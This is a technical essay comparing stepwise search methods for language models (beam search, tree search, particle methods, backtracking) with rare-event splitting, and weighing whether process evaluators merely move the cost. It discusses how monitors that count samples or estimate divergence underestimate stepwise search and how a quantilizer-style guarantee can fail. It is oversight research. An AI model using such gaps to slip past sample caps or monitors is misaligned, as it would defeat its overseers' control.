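Two systems with identical outputs, and so identical divergence from the base model, can therefore differ by a factor of 500,000 in the number of steps they draw. Beirami and colleagues' method of estimating the divergence from the number of draws M, which they derived for whole-output search, does not work for stepwise search. If a stepwise searcher returns one finished string and the monitor counts finished strings, M is 1 and the estimate is zero, but the true divergence is 13.9 nats. Counting all forty step draws as samples raises the estimate only to about 4.3 nats.

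### The same principle in rare-event simulation

Engineers and physicists exploited this difference for decades before language models existed. They often need the probability of an event too rare to appear in ordinary simulation, such as a network buffer overflowing. To estimate a probability p to a fixed relative accuracy, plain simulation needs a number of runs proportional to 1/p, the same exponential number of samples that selecting whole outputs requires.

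In 1951, Kahn and Harris described a way around this for simulations of particles passing through matter. Whenever a particle enters a more important region, the program splits it into two, each with half the weight, which then continue independently. Promising paths multiply while the rest die out, and the weights keep the final estimate correct on average.

The modern name is *multilevel splitting*. It starts by choosing intermediate events, each of which must happen before the next can, and writes the rare probability as a product:

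$$P(A) = P(A_1)\,P(A_2 \mid A_1) \cdots P(A_m \mid A_{m-1})$$

*Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015) explains that each factor is much larger than the product and therefore much easier to estimate. Suppose the event has probability 2^-20 and there are twenty levels, and a path has a 1/2 chance of reaching each level from the one below. In the ideal case, where every level gets 1,000 fresh and independent runs, the estimate of each factor has a relative error of about 3%. Their product has a relative error of about 14% and takes 20,000 short runs in total. Plain simulation needs about 52 million runs for the same accuracy. In only 20,000 plain runs, the event would have a 2% chance of occurring even once.

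In 1999, Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues worked out in *Multilevel Splitting for Estimating Rare Event Probabilities* how many copies to make of each path. If a path at one level reaches the next with probability p, the program should split it into about 1/p copies, so that on average one gets through. The number of paths then stays roughly constant, and the work grows linearly with the number of levels if each path segment takes about the same amount of computation. With fewer copies, the paths die out before they reach the event, and with more, their number grows exponentially.

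They tested this on a simulated network in which a queue grows to 40 jobs before the system empties. The exact probability of this event, which they could compute separately, is 2.02 × 10^-15, or about 49 bits. They placed a threshold at every second job, for twenty levels, and ran each experiment for about 500 seconds on a workstation. With five copies per split, close to the ideal of 5.4, the estimate was 1.98 × 10^-15, with a margin of about 6%. The program started 490,000 paths from the empty system. In plain simulation, that many paths would have had about one chance in a billion of producing the event. With eight copies per split, the program spent so long on the extra paths that it finished only 1,150 starts, and the margin grew to 34%.

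Splitting can also produce examples of the rare event, which are closer to what a searcher wants than an estimate of its probability. *Sampling Conditionally on a Rare Event via Generalized Splitting* (2019) uses splitting for this purpose. Its scores come from a known function of the simulated system's state, so nobody has to train a model to judge whether a path is promising.

### Right judgments, available early

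Even a known score can be misleading. Glasserman and colleagues also simulated two queues in series, where jobs leaving the first join the second, and estimated the probability that the second reaches 100 jobs before the system empties. They split paths according to the length of the second queue, which seems the obvious measure of progress. This worked when the second queue was the bottleneck, but when the first was, the estimate was 7.85 × 10^-32, about forty times too low.

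The most likely way for the second queue to overflow in that system is for the first to fill up and then drain into it. A path like this looks unpromising for a long time, because the second queue is still short. The paths that reached the halfway threshold in the simulation mostly had a nearly empty first queue, so little was left to drain into the second queue and bring it to 100. The program used most of its computation on these paths.

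Both proofs assume that such errors don't occur. Botta and colleagues' result for coin flips requires a perfect process evaluator, and Rohatgi and colleagues' figure of H × C_step requires the true values.

The argument also depends on being able to judge steps separately. Along any acceptable output, the value rises from 2^-k at the start to 1 at the end, and stepwise search needs few samples only if the value rises in many small stages. If nineteen of twenty steps are routine and all 20 bits depend on one choice among very many possibilities, a perfect evaluator lets the searcher avoid redrawing the routine steps, but the hard step still takes about a million draws.

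Finally, the searcher must be able to learn the values before the output is finished. Simon's intact safe has the same values as the defective one. If the first three dials are right, random settings of the other seven open the safe with probability 1/100^7, and if any of the three is wrong, the probability is zero. Before all ten dials are set, the searcher can tell which case holds only from the defective safe's clicks. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that computing the true value is typically intractable for language models too.

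## How beam search, tree search and particle methods select over prefixes

Redrawing each step until it passes is the simplest stepwise search, but it needs an evaluator that answers yes or no. Learned evaluators usually return graded scores, which beam search, tree search and particle methods use to decide which prefixes to extend. These methods differ in how many prefixes they keep at once, whether they can return to one they have dropped, and how closely their outputs resemble the base model's.

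Beam search, tree search and particle methods can be compared on a toy task in which an output has 20 steps, each independently good with probability 1/2, and its score is the number of good steps. The base model's outputs score 10 on average, and about one in a million scores 20. If the process evaluator is exact, a prefix of h steps, g of them good, has the value g + (20 − h)/2, because on average half of the remaining steps will be good. Each good step therefore raises the value by 1/2, and each bad one lowers it by 1/2.

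The three resources every method uses are step draws from the base model, evaluator calls, and sequential time. Sequential time is the number of draws that must be made one after another, even on hardware that can make many at once.

Best-of-16 over whole outputs takes 320 step draws, 16 evaluator calls and the time of 20 consecutive draws. Its average score is 13.9, which is the sum, for s from 1 to 20, of the probability that at least one of the 16 outputs scores s or more. For s = 14, a single output scores below 14 with probability 94.2%, so all 16 do with probability 0.942^16, or 39%, and at least one reaches 14 with probability 61%.

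### Best-of-n in blocks

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, apply best-of-n to one block of text at a time. Their method draws K continuations of M tokens each from the base model, scores the resulting prefixes, keeps the best one and discards the rest. It then repeats this from the prefix it kept, until it accepts a block that ends the output. If a block is as long as the whole output, this is ordinary best-of-K. On the toy task, sixteen candidates per block give these results:

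| Steps per block | Evaluator calls | Average score | Chance that all 20 are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 13.9 | 0.0015% |
| 10 | 32 | 15.4 | 0.02% |
| 5 | 64 | 17.4 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 160 | 19.9 | 90% |
| 1 | 320 | 20.0 | 99.97% |

Every row uses 320 step draws and takes as long as 20 sequential draws, plus one round of evaluation per block. The rows differ only in when the candidates are evaluated. With single-step blocks, the method fails at a step only when all sixteen candidates are bad, which has probability 1/65,536.

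Choosing between two candidates at each step gives better results than choosing among sixteen whole outputs. Each step is then good with probability 3/4, so the output averages 15 good steps out of 20 and takes 40 step draws. Reaching the same average by choosing among whole outputs takes about 55 of them, or 1,100 step draws.

The KL divergence from the base model also grows with the number of blocks. Mudgal and colleagues bound it by summing the best-of-K formula over the blocks. For K = 16 the formula gives 1.84 nats, so the bound is 1.84 nats for whole outputs, 7.3 nats for blocks of five steps and 36.7 nats for single steps. The single-step bound is far too high here, because selection can at most double the probability of a good step, which limits the true divergence to 20 × ln 2, or 13.9 nats.

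Selecting by block also shortens the wait, because a reader of a long essay can start on the first block as soon as the search accepts it, while best-of-K has to finish K essays before it can show one. The reduction in samples is smaller on real text than on the toy task. Mudgal and colleagues matched the reward of best-of-K with up to ten times fewer candidates, and *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that four candidates per 16-token block beat sixteen whole responses.

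Mudgal and colleagues also describe a version that discards nothing. It changes the probabilities from which the next token comes:

$$\pi_\lambda(z \mid \text{prefix}) \;\propto\; \pi(z \mid \text{prefix})\; e^{\lambda V(\text{prefix},\, z)}$$

Here z is a possible next token, V is the value of the prefix with z added, and λ sets the strength of the control. In the toy task, λ = 3 makes each step good with probability 95%. With 20 step draws, the output averages 19 good steps, and its distribution is 10 nats (14.5 bits) from the base model's. The method needs the base model's next-token probabilities and a value for every possible next token. The scorer in *Controlled Decoding* provides those values in one call per token.

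### Beam search

*Beam search* carries several prefixes forward, whereas blockwise best-of-n carries only one. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tests a version that draws N first steps, scores them with a PRM and keeps the best N/M. The search then draws M continuations of each, which makes N candidates again, and repeats the scoring and selection until the solutions are complete or it has gone through 40 rounds. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) points out that best-of-n is the special case of a beam that is N wide and one step deep.

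With N = 16 and M = 4, the search keeps four prefixes per round and uses as much compute on the toy task as best-of-16 at every step. It returns a perfect output in about 99.9% of runs, slightly below the 99.97% for best-of-16. Keeping spare prefixes doesn't help when the evaluator is exact and the steps are independent, and it leaves a perfect prefix with only four continuations instead of sixteen when its rivals are flawed.

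Keeping extra prefixes helps when the evaluator detects bad steps late. Suppose it can detect a bad step only after the next step has been drawn, but it scores finished outputs exactly. Blockwise best-of-16 chooses among sixteen candidates that differ only in a step the evaluator can't assess yet, so its choice is random and its average score is 10.5. A beam of four carries four versions of that step into the next round. With the same number of draws, it averages 18.8, because it ends up with a bad step only if all four versions are bad, which has probability 1/16.

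The beams in published experiments are about this size. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) keeps four prefixes and draws 4, 8 or 12 continuations of each, so the PRM scores 16, 32 or 48 candidates per round. In *From Correctness to Utility* (2026), a step is up to 256 tokens long and ends at a natural boundary, such as the end of a sentence.

Since every candidate needs a score, the evaluator can become the bottleneck. *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (2026) therefore starts with a symbolic check that takes little compute and calls the PRM only for the steps that pass. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a PRM that writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict, typically in 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. At that length, the toy task's 320 evaluator calls would take at least 320,000 tokens.

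A beam can also rank prefixes without a PRM, by their probability under the base model. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) analyses this version, in which a reward model scores only the finished outputs. Ranking by probability is useless on the toy task, where good and bad steps are equally probable. It helps only if the right answer stays more probable than the alternatives at every step. He and colleagues show that without this assumption, a beam that keeps one prefix can lose the right answer at least three times in four, however many samples it draws.

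The beam can fail even under that assumption, because it estimates probabilities from samples and cannot recover a prefix after pruning it. He and colleagues constructed a family of such cases. In one, the right token has a probability of 2% at every step, and with 156 draws per prefix the beam loses the right answer at least half the time. Among the many improbable wrong tokens, some turn up by chance, look more probable than they are, and displace the right one. Ignoring tokens that turn up too rarely fixes most of this problem. The number of draws needed per prefix then grows nearly in proportion to the single-step coverage ratio, whereas for the plain beam it can grow with the square of that ratio.

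Pruning by value can discard the best outputs even when the values are exact. A different task might have two equally likely openings. The first always leads to a score of 12. The second leads to 20 a quarter of the time and to 8 otherwise, for an average of 11. A beam that ranks by value fills up with the first opening and ends at 12, while best-of-16 over whole outputs finds a 20 in 88% of runs. This happens because a prefix's value is the average score the base model achieves from there without further selection. A search that will select further should also take the upper tail into account.

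### Monte Carlo tree search

*Monte Carlo tree search*, or MCTS, which became famous through programs that play Go, avoids permanent pruning. It stores every prefix it has tried in a tree, along with the average score of the attempts that passed through it. Each round has four phases:

1. *Selection.* Starting from the empty prefix, the search moves down the tree. At each branching it takes the continuation with the highest average plus a bonus for continuations it has rarely tried.
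2. *Expansion.* When it reaches a prefix that it has not fully explored, it draws a new next step and adds the longer prefix to the tree.
3. *Evaluation.* It estimates the value of the new prefix, either with a process evaluator or with a *rollout*, which means drawing the remaining steps and scoring the finished output.
4. *Backup.* It adds the result to the average of every prefix on the path.

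A common choice for the bonus is c√(ln N / n), where N is the number of visits to the current prefix, n is the number of visits to the continuation, and c is a constant. The bonus grows while a continuation goes unvisited, so the search eventually returns to it. In the example with two openings, MCTS would at first prefer the safe one. It would find completions that score 20 when it returned to the risky one, and would concentrate on those until that opening's average rose above 12.

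With a process evaluator, a round takes one step draw and one evaluator call. Rollouts need only an outcome evaluator, but they are noisy. In the toy task, a good first step has a value of 10.5 and a bad one 9.5, while the score of a single rollout has a standard deviation of about 2.2. Telling the two steps apart with 98% reliability takes about 38 rollouts of each, or 1,444 step draws, more than four times as many as best-of-16 uses in total. Later comparisons take fewer draws because fewer steps remain. Choosing all twenty steps this way takes about 9,900 step draws and brings the average score to roughly 19.5. The same number of draws would produce 494 whole outputs, the best of which would score 16.5 on average.

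A searcher with only an outcome evaluator can still search step by step here, because the score gives partial credit and each good step raises the average score of the rollouts. If the score were 1 for a perfect output and 0 for anything else, a rollout from a good first step would succeed once in 524,288 attempts on average, and a rollout from a bad first step would never succeed. Almost every rollout from either step would score 0, so the search would again need exponentially many samples.

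Snell and colleagues tested *lookahead search*, a relative of MCTS. It works like beam search but extends each candidate by up to k further steps, always taking the most probable token, and ranks the candidate by the PRM's score at the end of the extension. They estimate that this takes k + 1 times as much computation as ordinary beam search. They left out MCTS's random exploration because, they argued, it mainly serves to learn a value function and their PRM was already trained. The extra steps are unnecessary with an exact evaluator, so a lookahead of three on the toy task would quadruple the draws for no gain.

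MCTS is also hard to run in parallel, since each selection depends on averages that the previous round has just changed.

### Particle methods

*Sequential Monte Carlo*, or SMC, is the language-model counterpart of the splitting methods from rare-event simulation. It carries N prefixes, called particles, and aims to return outputs in proportion to the base model's probability times a reward. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, analyse the standard algorithm. At every step, it draws one continuation of each particle from the base model and gives the particle the weight

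$$w = \frac{V(\text{new prefix})}{V(\text{old prefix})}$$

It then draws N particles, with replacement, in proportion to these weights. Particles that improved tend to be drawn several times, and the others tend to be dropped. After the last step, it draws one finished output in proportion to the weights.

The choice of reward matters more in SMC than in beam search, which uses only the ranking. If the reward is the toy task's score itself, an output with 20 good steps gets only twice the weight of one with 10, and even a perfect sampler averages 10.5 good steps, barely more than the base model. The low average comes from the reward rather than from SMC, since 10.5 is the correct average for that target.

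Getting perfect outputs requires a reward of 1 when all twenty steps are good and 0 otherwise. The value of a prefix is then its chance of being completed perfectly, so a good step doubles it and a bad step reduces it to zero. Resampling removes about half the particles at each step and leaves an average of two copies of each of the others. With sixteen particles, the search fails only if all of them draw a bad step in the same round, so it succeeds in 99.97% of runs, the same rate as best-of-16 at every step.

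SMC would also handle the two openings correctly if the reward were 1 for a score of 20 and 0 otherwise, because the safe opening would then have a value of 0 and the risky one a value of 1/4. Rohatgi and colleagues note that even with exact values for a sampling target, methods designed to maximize reward can get less reward than methods designed to sample.

Resampling reduces diversity. After twenty rounds of dropping and copying particles, the sixteen finished outputs often all descend from the same first step. *Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes two usual remedies. The first is to resample only when the weights have become very uneven, as measured by the *effective sample size*, which is one divided by the sum of the squared normalized weights. If eight of sixteen particles have weight zero and the rest have equal weights, the effective sample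 size is 8. The second is to redraw the last few blocks of duplicated particles and accept or reject the change with a probability that preserves the target distribution. The paper's method trains no PRM and uses rollouts when it has to estimate how a prefix is likely to turn out.

Another variant, *twisted* SMC, guides sampling with a learned estimate of how promising each prefix is. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a form that uses the verifier only at the end, on finished answers.

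With a single particle, SMC returns an ordinary draw from the base model because there are no other particles to select from. Golowich and colleagues prove that even with exact values, SMC needs a number of particles that grows at least as fast as √H to sample with any accuracy. Stepwise rejection needs only one prefix when the values are exact, so they combine the two methods. Their modified algorithm picks a surviving particle at random, extends it, and accepts the extension with a probability proportional to the value ratio, repeating until it has N new particles.

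### Rejection with backtracking

Stepwise rejection redraws only the latest step, so it cannot fix an earlier mistake. Botta and colleagues give an algorithm that can erase more. It draws a token and checks the prefix with the process evaluator. If the evaluator rejects the prefix, the algorithm erases the last B tokens and fills those positions with the base model's most probable tokens. After Q such corrections, it generates the rest without checking.

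Every pass through the loop moves the output forward by at least one position, so generating D tokens with up to Q backtracks of B tokens each takes at most about D + QB generator calls. For D = 20 and four backtracks of four tokens each, the limit is about 36 calls. Plain rejection has no such limit, but if the evaluator is perfect, it always ends with an acceptable output. The backtracking search can run out of quota and return a bad one.

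Filling the gap with the most probable tokens makes sense if the model makes mistakes mainly after unusual prefixes, which is what Botta and colleagues found in their experiments. It would not help on the toy task, where a bad step is as probable as a good one.

Rohatgi and colleagues turn backtracking into a random walk over prefixes. Each move either appends a step or deletes the last one, with probabilities that depend on the base model and the values. They designed the walk to tolerate errors in those values, but it is slow. With exact values, it is as likely to go back as forward, so it needs about H² moves to get H steps from its starting point. A 20-step output takes about 400 sequential moves, while SMC advances all its particles together and finishes in 20 rounds.

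On the toy task, the costs of the main methods compare as follows:

| Method | Step draws | Evaluator calls | Draws in sequence | When it drops prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 at every step | 320 | 320 | 20 | Every step, all but one |
| Beam search, four prefixes | 320 | 320 | 20 | Every step, all but four |
| SMC, sixteen particles | 320 | 320 | 20 | Every step, at random by weight |
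| Stepwise rejection | 40 on average | 40 on average | 40 on average | As soon as a step fails |
| Tree search with rollouts | about 9,900 | about 760, on finished outputs | about 210 if rollouts run together | Never for good |

### Finding one success and sampling from all of them

Beam search and best-of-n look for one high-scoring output. SMC and the random walk are designed to sample successful outputs in the proportions in which the base model produces them, as drawing whole outputs until one succeeds would. Botta and colleagues note that finding one success is easier and often enough. Someone who needs a proof or a working program rarely needs it to be typical of the model's successful outputs.

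Stepwise rejection with a yes-or-no evaluator solves only the easier task, as the three-token example showed. Botta and colleagues' Proposition 2 covers the same target for strings of any length. The distortion there is mild because only one acceptable string comes up twice as often as each of the others, and that string hardly ever comes up when the strings are long.

The same mechanism can have a much larger effect. Suppose an output of the toy task counts as a success if at least 15 of its 20 steps are good. A yes-or-no evaluator accepts any prefix that can still succeed, so it accepts the first five bad steps and rejects every bad step after that. The base model typically takes five bad steps within the first ten, and the search then forces all the remaining steps to be good. More than 99% of the search's outputs have exactly 15 good steps, with the bad steps concentrated near the beginning.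 Among the base model's successes, only 71% have exactly 15 good steps, and the bad steps are spread evenly.

Values correct this distortion too, as in the three-token example. The value of a prefix is now its chance of ending with 15 or more good steps. The searcher draws a step and accepts it with probability equal to half the ratio of the new value to the old. The ratio never exceeds 2 and averages 1, so each step takes two draws on average and the whole output takes 40. That is only about 10 more than the yes-or-no search, while drawing whole outputs until one succeeds takes about 970. But fair sampling needs an evaluator that gives the probability of success, whereas the yes-or-no search only needs one that tells whether success is possible.

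Fair sampling and the yes-or-no search differ greatly in how far they can raise the probability of a single output. About one base-model output in 48 succeeds, so fair sampling makes every success 48 times as likely, and expected harm is at most 48 times the base model's. This is the quantilizer's guarantee, and it holds however few draws the sampling took. The yes-or-no search accepts the same set of outputs, but in 1 run out of 32 it returns the one with five bad steps followed by fifteen good ones. The base model produces that output about once in a million draws, so the search makes it 32,768 times as likely. If that output were harmful, a guarantee based on the overall success rate would be too low by a factor of nearly 700.

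## The case that the cost moves into the evaluator

Stepwise search needs few draws because a process evaluator identifies the prefixes worth keeping, but the calculations so far have left out the resources needed to build that evaluator. One objection is that the information in it had to come from earlier work, which may have used as many samples as the search then saves. Rohatgi and colleagues concede that the benefits of such methods are "far from apparent" once the resources needed to learn a good evaluator are included. If the objection is right, rare outputs still take as many samples in total, and a limit on samples could still work if it included those used to build the evaluator.

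### A hidden string

Botta and colleagues construct a case in which only exhaustive search works. An output has D bits and is acceptable if it contains an even number of ones. The base model flips a fair coin for each of the first D − 1 bits, then sets the last bit so that the number of ones is odd. The only exception is one string of D − 1 bits, unknown to the searcher, after which the model sets the last bit so that the number is even.

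The searcher has to return an acceptable output that the base model could have produced, and the only one is the hidden string plus its last bit. A string of D zeros has an even number of ones, but it doesn't work unless the hidden string is all zeros, because the base model would have made the last bit a one.

Asking the base model to continue a short prefix reveals nothing, because the next bit is a coin flip whatever the hidden string is. Asking it to continue a string of D − 1 bits reveals only whether that string is the hidden one. Botta and colleagues' Theorem 1 states that any algorithm therefore needs at least 2^(D−1) calls to the base model, which is about a million for D = 21. (A searcher who tries the strings in random order finds the hidden one about halfway through the list on average, so the figure is best read as an order of magnitude.)

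The ideal verifier from the paper's other theorems does not help here. It accepts any prefix that can be continued to a string with an even number of ones, and every unfinished string can be. A useful evaluator would have to accept only the beginnings of the hidden string. With D = 21, stepwise search would then take an average of two draws for each of the first twenty bits and one for the last, or 41 in total. But anyone could recover the hidden string by querying this evaluator one bit at a time, so whoever built it must have already known the string or found it by a search on the order of a million calls.

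The construction is artificial, but Botta and colleagues consider the obstacle plausible in practice, because language models often behave unpredictably on long, unusual strings, and finding out how they behave takes many queries.

### Easy to check, hard to generate

In Theorem 2, the searcher knows everything about the problem and still can't solve it quickly. The task is a version of the knapsack problem in which the searcher is given D whole-number weights and must pick some that add up exactly to a target. An output is a string of D bits, where a one means the corresponding weight is picked. Checking a finished string takes a few additions. The base model must give every string some chance of appearing, but it can be as simple as a fair coin flip for each bit.

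Generating an acceptable string is NP-hard, because a fast method for it would also solve the knapsack problem. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only as a power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

A perfect process evaluator would make the task easy, so the evaluator itself must be hard to compute. Suppose the weights are 7, 12, 19, 23, 31 and 40 and the target is 50. A prefix that skips the 7 and takes the 12 can succeed only if some of the last four weights add up to 38. Deciding that is another knapsack problem, only slightly smaller than the first. (None of them do, so the prefix is a dead end.)

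Botta and colleagues note that the problem is only weakly NP-hard, which means it is hard when the numbers are large. When they are small, one can compute the evaluator in advance. For sixty weights of at most 1,000, a table can record, for each position and each remaining amount, whether the weights still to come can make up that amount. The table has about 3.6 million entries, while there are 2^60, or about 10^18, possible outputs. Once the table is built, judging a prefix takes a single lookup. With weights of twenty digits, the same table would have about 300,000 times as many entries as there are outputs.

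The table is practical to compute when the numbers are small because many prefixes share the same running total, so one entry covers them all. Whether an evaluator can use less computation than the search it replaces depends largely on this kind of sharing.

### Estimating values by completion

A searcher without an evaluator can estimate a prefix's value by sampling completions, as developers do when they train process reward models (PRMs). If the value is 2^-k, only about one in 2^k completions succeeds, so the estimate takes exponentially many samples, just as selecting whole outputs does.

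In the coin-flip example with a target of twenty zeros, seeing one success takes about half a million completions after one correct step, about a thousand after ten and 32 after fifteen. Estimates therefore need the most completions at the beginning, when the most flips remain. These early estimates also come too late to be useful. The first successful completion produces a string of twenty zeros, so the searcher has found the answer before choosing the first step.

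Using completions more cleverly doesn't help in general. Rohatgi and colleagues' worst-case lower bound, which is proportional to the whole-output coverage ratio C_whole, also applies to a searcher who trains an evaluator on scored completions and then searches with it. The training can't take few scores, because the two stages together would then beat the bound. So when acceptable outputs follow no pattern, building an evaluator for a single prompt takes about as many scores as the search it replaces. Partial credit can avoid this, as it did in the toy task.

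The same problem affects training labels for PRMs. *SCAN* (2025) uses a common rule that counts a step as correct if at least one completion from it reaches the right final answer. With eight completions per step, this rule mislabels a correct step 92% of the time if the model succeeds from that step only 1% of the time. *SCAN* attributes such errors mainly to the limitations of the model that writes the completions. These labels are most reliable on problems the model already solves fairly often, where search is least needed.

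Longer outputs take more computation to label. Labelling one 20-step solution with eight completions from every unfinished prefix takes 1,520 step draws, as much text as 76 complete solutions. A 200-step solution takes about 159,000, because there are ten times as many prefixes and the completions are on average ten times as long. *P2S* (2026) calls this method computationally prohibitive for that reason.

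### Where useful prefix scores come from

Process evaluators do exist, so their information must come from something other than brute-force completion of the prompt at hand.

Some goals break down into parts that a simple rule can check. Rohatgi and colleagues asked a small language model for a 32-token sentence without the letter "e". The model succeeded in 6 of 10,000 attempts, so one success takes nearly 1,700 whole outputs on average, or about 10.7 bits of selection. The obvious process evaluator rejects a prefix as soon as it contains an "e", and it needs no training.

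This rule takes almost no compute to check because it depends only on the text so far, but it doesn't identify which prefixes will be hard to continue. After some prefixes, nearly every token the model is likely to write next contains an "e" and so breaks the rule. In a shorter, sixteen-token version of the task, one stepwise search got stuck this way and took 148,251 steps. Another search satisfied the rule with a misspelling, "two hamburgars".

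Developers also build checks by hand for less clearly defined goals. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about financial reports and checks the intermediate arithmetic and the source of each citation, without access to the correct answers. In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), a developer breaks science questions into smaller tasks and inspects the output of each one, always with the correct answer at hand. The information in these evaluators comes from people who understand the task, and a count of samples doesn't include it.

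People can also label the steps directly. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) describes the best-known example, a 2023 study by Lightman and colleagues. Human reviewers checked every reasoning step in solutions to mathematics problems, and a verifier was trained to predict their verdicts. This verifier improved performance by about 8% over verifiers trained on final answers. Fine-tuning took an estimated 0.001% of the pre-training computation, so the main expense was the reviewers' time.

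*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) calls that annotation the bottleneck and traces the attempts to replace it. Math-Shepherd replaced human labels with automatic completions in 2024, and a 2025 study found that labels from a language model acting as judge gave better training data than completions did. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) recommends such a judge for conversations, where completions are impractical because each would need a real user to reply. When an answer has no clear steps, the paper scores the unfinished text with a reward model trained on complete responses.

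Finally, a developer can train an evaluator on final outcomes alone. *AutoPSV* (2024) proves that a model trained to predict the final result from each prefix learns to estimate the probability of success from there, which is the value. Each scored output then provides a training example at every step, without further completions. A single example is very noisy because it records only whether one attempt succeeded, so training relies on pooling examples from similar prefixes.

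### Spreading the cost over many prompts

The main reply to the objection is that a developer trains the evaluator once and can then use it on any number of prompts, so the training compute per prompt can become negligible.

The reply fails for a single prompt, as figures from Rohatgi and colleagues illustrate. They had a base model complete one difficult bracket-matching prompt 10,000 times and trained value networks on the results. The base model solved this prompt in 2.8% of attempts, so drawing whole outputs takes about 36 attempts per success, and the training data alone should have contained about 280 correct answers. With the trained values, plain stepwise sampling succeeded in 58% of attempts, which is about 1.7 attempts per success. That saves about 34 attempts per success, so the savings exceed the 10,000 training attempts only after nearly 300 correct answers to the same prompt.

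An evaluator needs fewer training responses per prompt when it is reused on many similar prompts. In another experiment, Rohatgi and colleagues drew one response to each of 50,000 programming prompts, trained one small network on them, and used it on 1,000 new prompts. That is fifty training responses for each new prompt, but if the network were used on a million more, it would be about one for every twenty. However, the new prompts were very similar to the old ones, since they all asked for a test of the same function, under one of ten names.

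Botta and colleagues needed even less data for their own bracket-matching task. They trained a single-layer evaluator with 1,024 adjustable numbers on 882 strings that a rule-based program had labeled correct or incorrect. The evaluator reduced errors on 10,000 prompts outside its training data. So little data was enough because the evaluator took its input from the base model's internal representations, which already contained most of the information it needed. Those representations came from pre-training, and the computation used for pre-training is shared across everything the model does.

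So the objection is wrong if it means that an evaluator always takes as much computation as the search it replaces, but it holds for problems that have nothing in common. In the hidden-string task, training an evaluator on a million other hidden strings does not help it with the next one. The knapsack table is an intermediate case, since it works for every target with the same weights but is useless for a new set of weights.

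Hard problems also have to resemble easy ones closely enough for the same evaluator to work on both. If the base model solves each training prompt with probability 2^-10, then 50,000 responses contain about 49 successes. At 2^-20, there is only a 5% chance of even one success, so the evaluator will probably have no correct responses to learn from. The developer then has to train the evaluator on easier problems and hope that it works on the harder ones. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) studies the corresponding question for generators that learn from final answers alone. In a simplified task, the generators learned a step-by-step method that worked on harder examples, provided the training data included enough simple ones. Without any simple examples, learning was intractable.

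Theory shows more exactly what the problems have to share. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that a learner can recover scores for single steps from data that contain only total scores. The amount of data needed depends on how much more often the wanted behaviour produces a given pair of situation and action than the data do. This coverage ratio can be exponentially smaller than the one for whole outputs. In the toy task, the score is the number of good steps and the situation is the position in the output. Always taking the good step produces each of its pairs twice as often as the base model does, so the ratio is 2, while the ratio for whole outputs is 2^20.

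The saving disappears if the situation has to include the entire prefix, as it may in ordinary text. At the last step, the prefix and the action together are the whole output, so the two ratios are equal. The saving also disappears if only a perfect output scores, because the situation must then include whether all steps so far were good, and the base model gets through the first nineteen steps without a mistake in only one of every 524,288 outputs.

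Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, distinguish the number of outputs that must be scored during training from the number that the model must generate. For a simple family of models described by d features, the number of scores can stay at roughly d² divided by the square of the permitted error, however rare good outputs are. But the number of generated outputs is, in the worst case, at least on the order of C_whole, even if the algorithm may sample from any retrained version of the model. Clever training can therefore reduce the number of human labels or proof checks and still need exponentially many samples.

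Foster and colleagues also prove that a learner can avoid this bound by exploring step by step, if the values are a linear function of known features of the prefix. The number of samples it needs then depends on the single-step ratio instead of C_whole. But someone has to supply features with that property, and for most tasks nobody knows whether the available ones have it.

### What training costs now

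Recent work suggests that PRMs can be trained on less data. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) finds that, for PRMs that handle images as well as text, training on a well-chosen 10% of the completions in existing training sets works at least as well as training on all of them. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* describes a way to score each token without training a PRM, by running a second language model over the text. That moves the cost again, to whoever trained the second model.

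Keeping an evaluator useful can take more work than building it. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) report in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* that PRMs trained on a fixed data set generalize poorly to new kinds of error. They therefore train a second model to generate errors that the PRM misses, while training the PRM to detect them. The problem-solving model was 3.4 percentage points more accurate with this PRM than with the strongest existing one, and 5.3 points more accurate on tasks unlike the training data.

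Changing the subject also adds work. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* lists separate PRMs for finance, code security, web browsing, database queries and operations research, which suggests that a PRM trained on mathematics doesn't simply carry over to other subjects.

Replacing the base model can also make an evaluator out of date, because a prefix's value depends on which model will complete it. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes labels from completions as highly sensitive to the model that wrote the completions. In *Why Agentic Theorem Prover Works* (2026), the guarantee for learned values covers only the kinds of partial proof that appeared in the training data, so it no longer holds if a new prover produces other kinds. A stronger search has the same effect, because it reaches prefixes that the base model rarely produced during training.

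Nobody can yet calculate in advance how hard it will be to train an adequate evaluator for a new task. Even a short formula can be hard to learn. In one of Rohatgi and colleagues' synthetic tasks, the value at many positions depends on whether a count of earlier bits is odd or even. Changing any one of those bits reverses the answer, so a network gains no accuracy from learning about only some of them. After hundreds of thousands of training completions, the networks were still much less accurate at these positions than at others. Rohatgi and colleagues list as an open problem a theory of process evaluators that accounts for how hard they are to train.

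## How accurate the process evaluator must be

Stepwise search needs few samples when the evaluator's values are correct, but a learned evaluator's values are only approximate. The arguments for and against a sample cap first differ on whether search with a flawed evaluator keeps the exponential saving. A cap still restrains real systems if evaluator errors eliminate the saving, but it fails even for systems with mediocre evaluators if the errors only reduce it.

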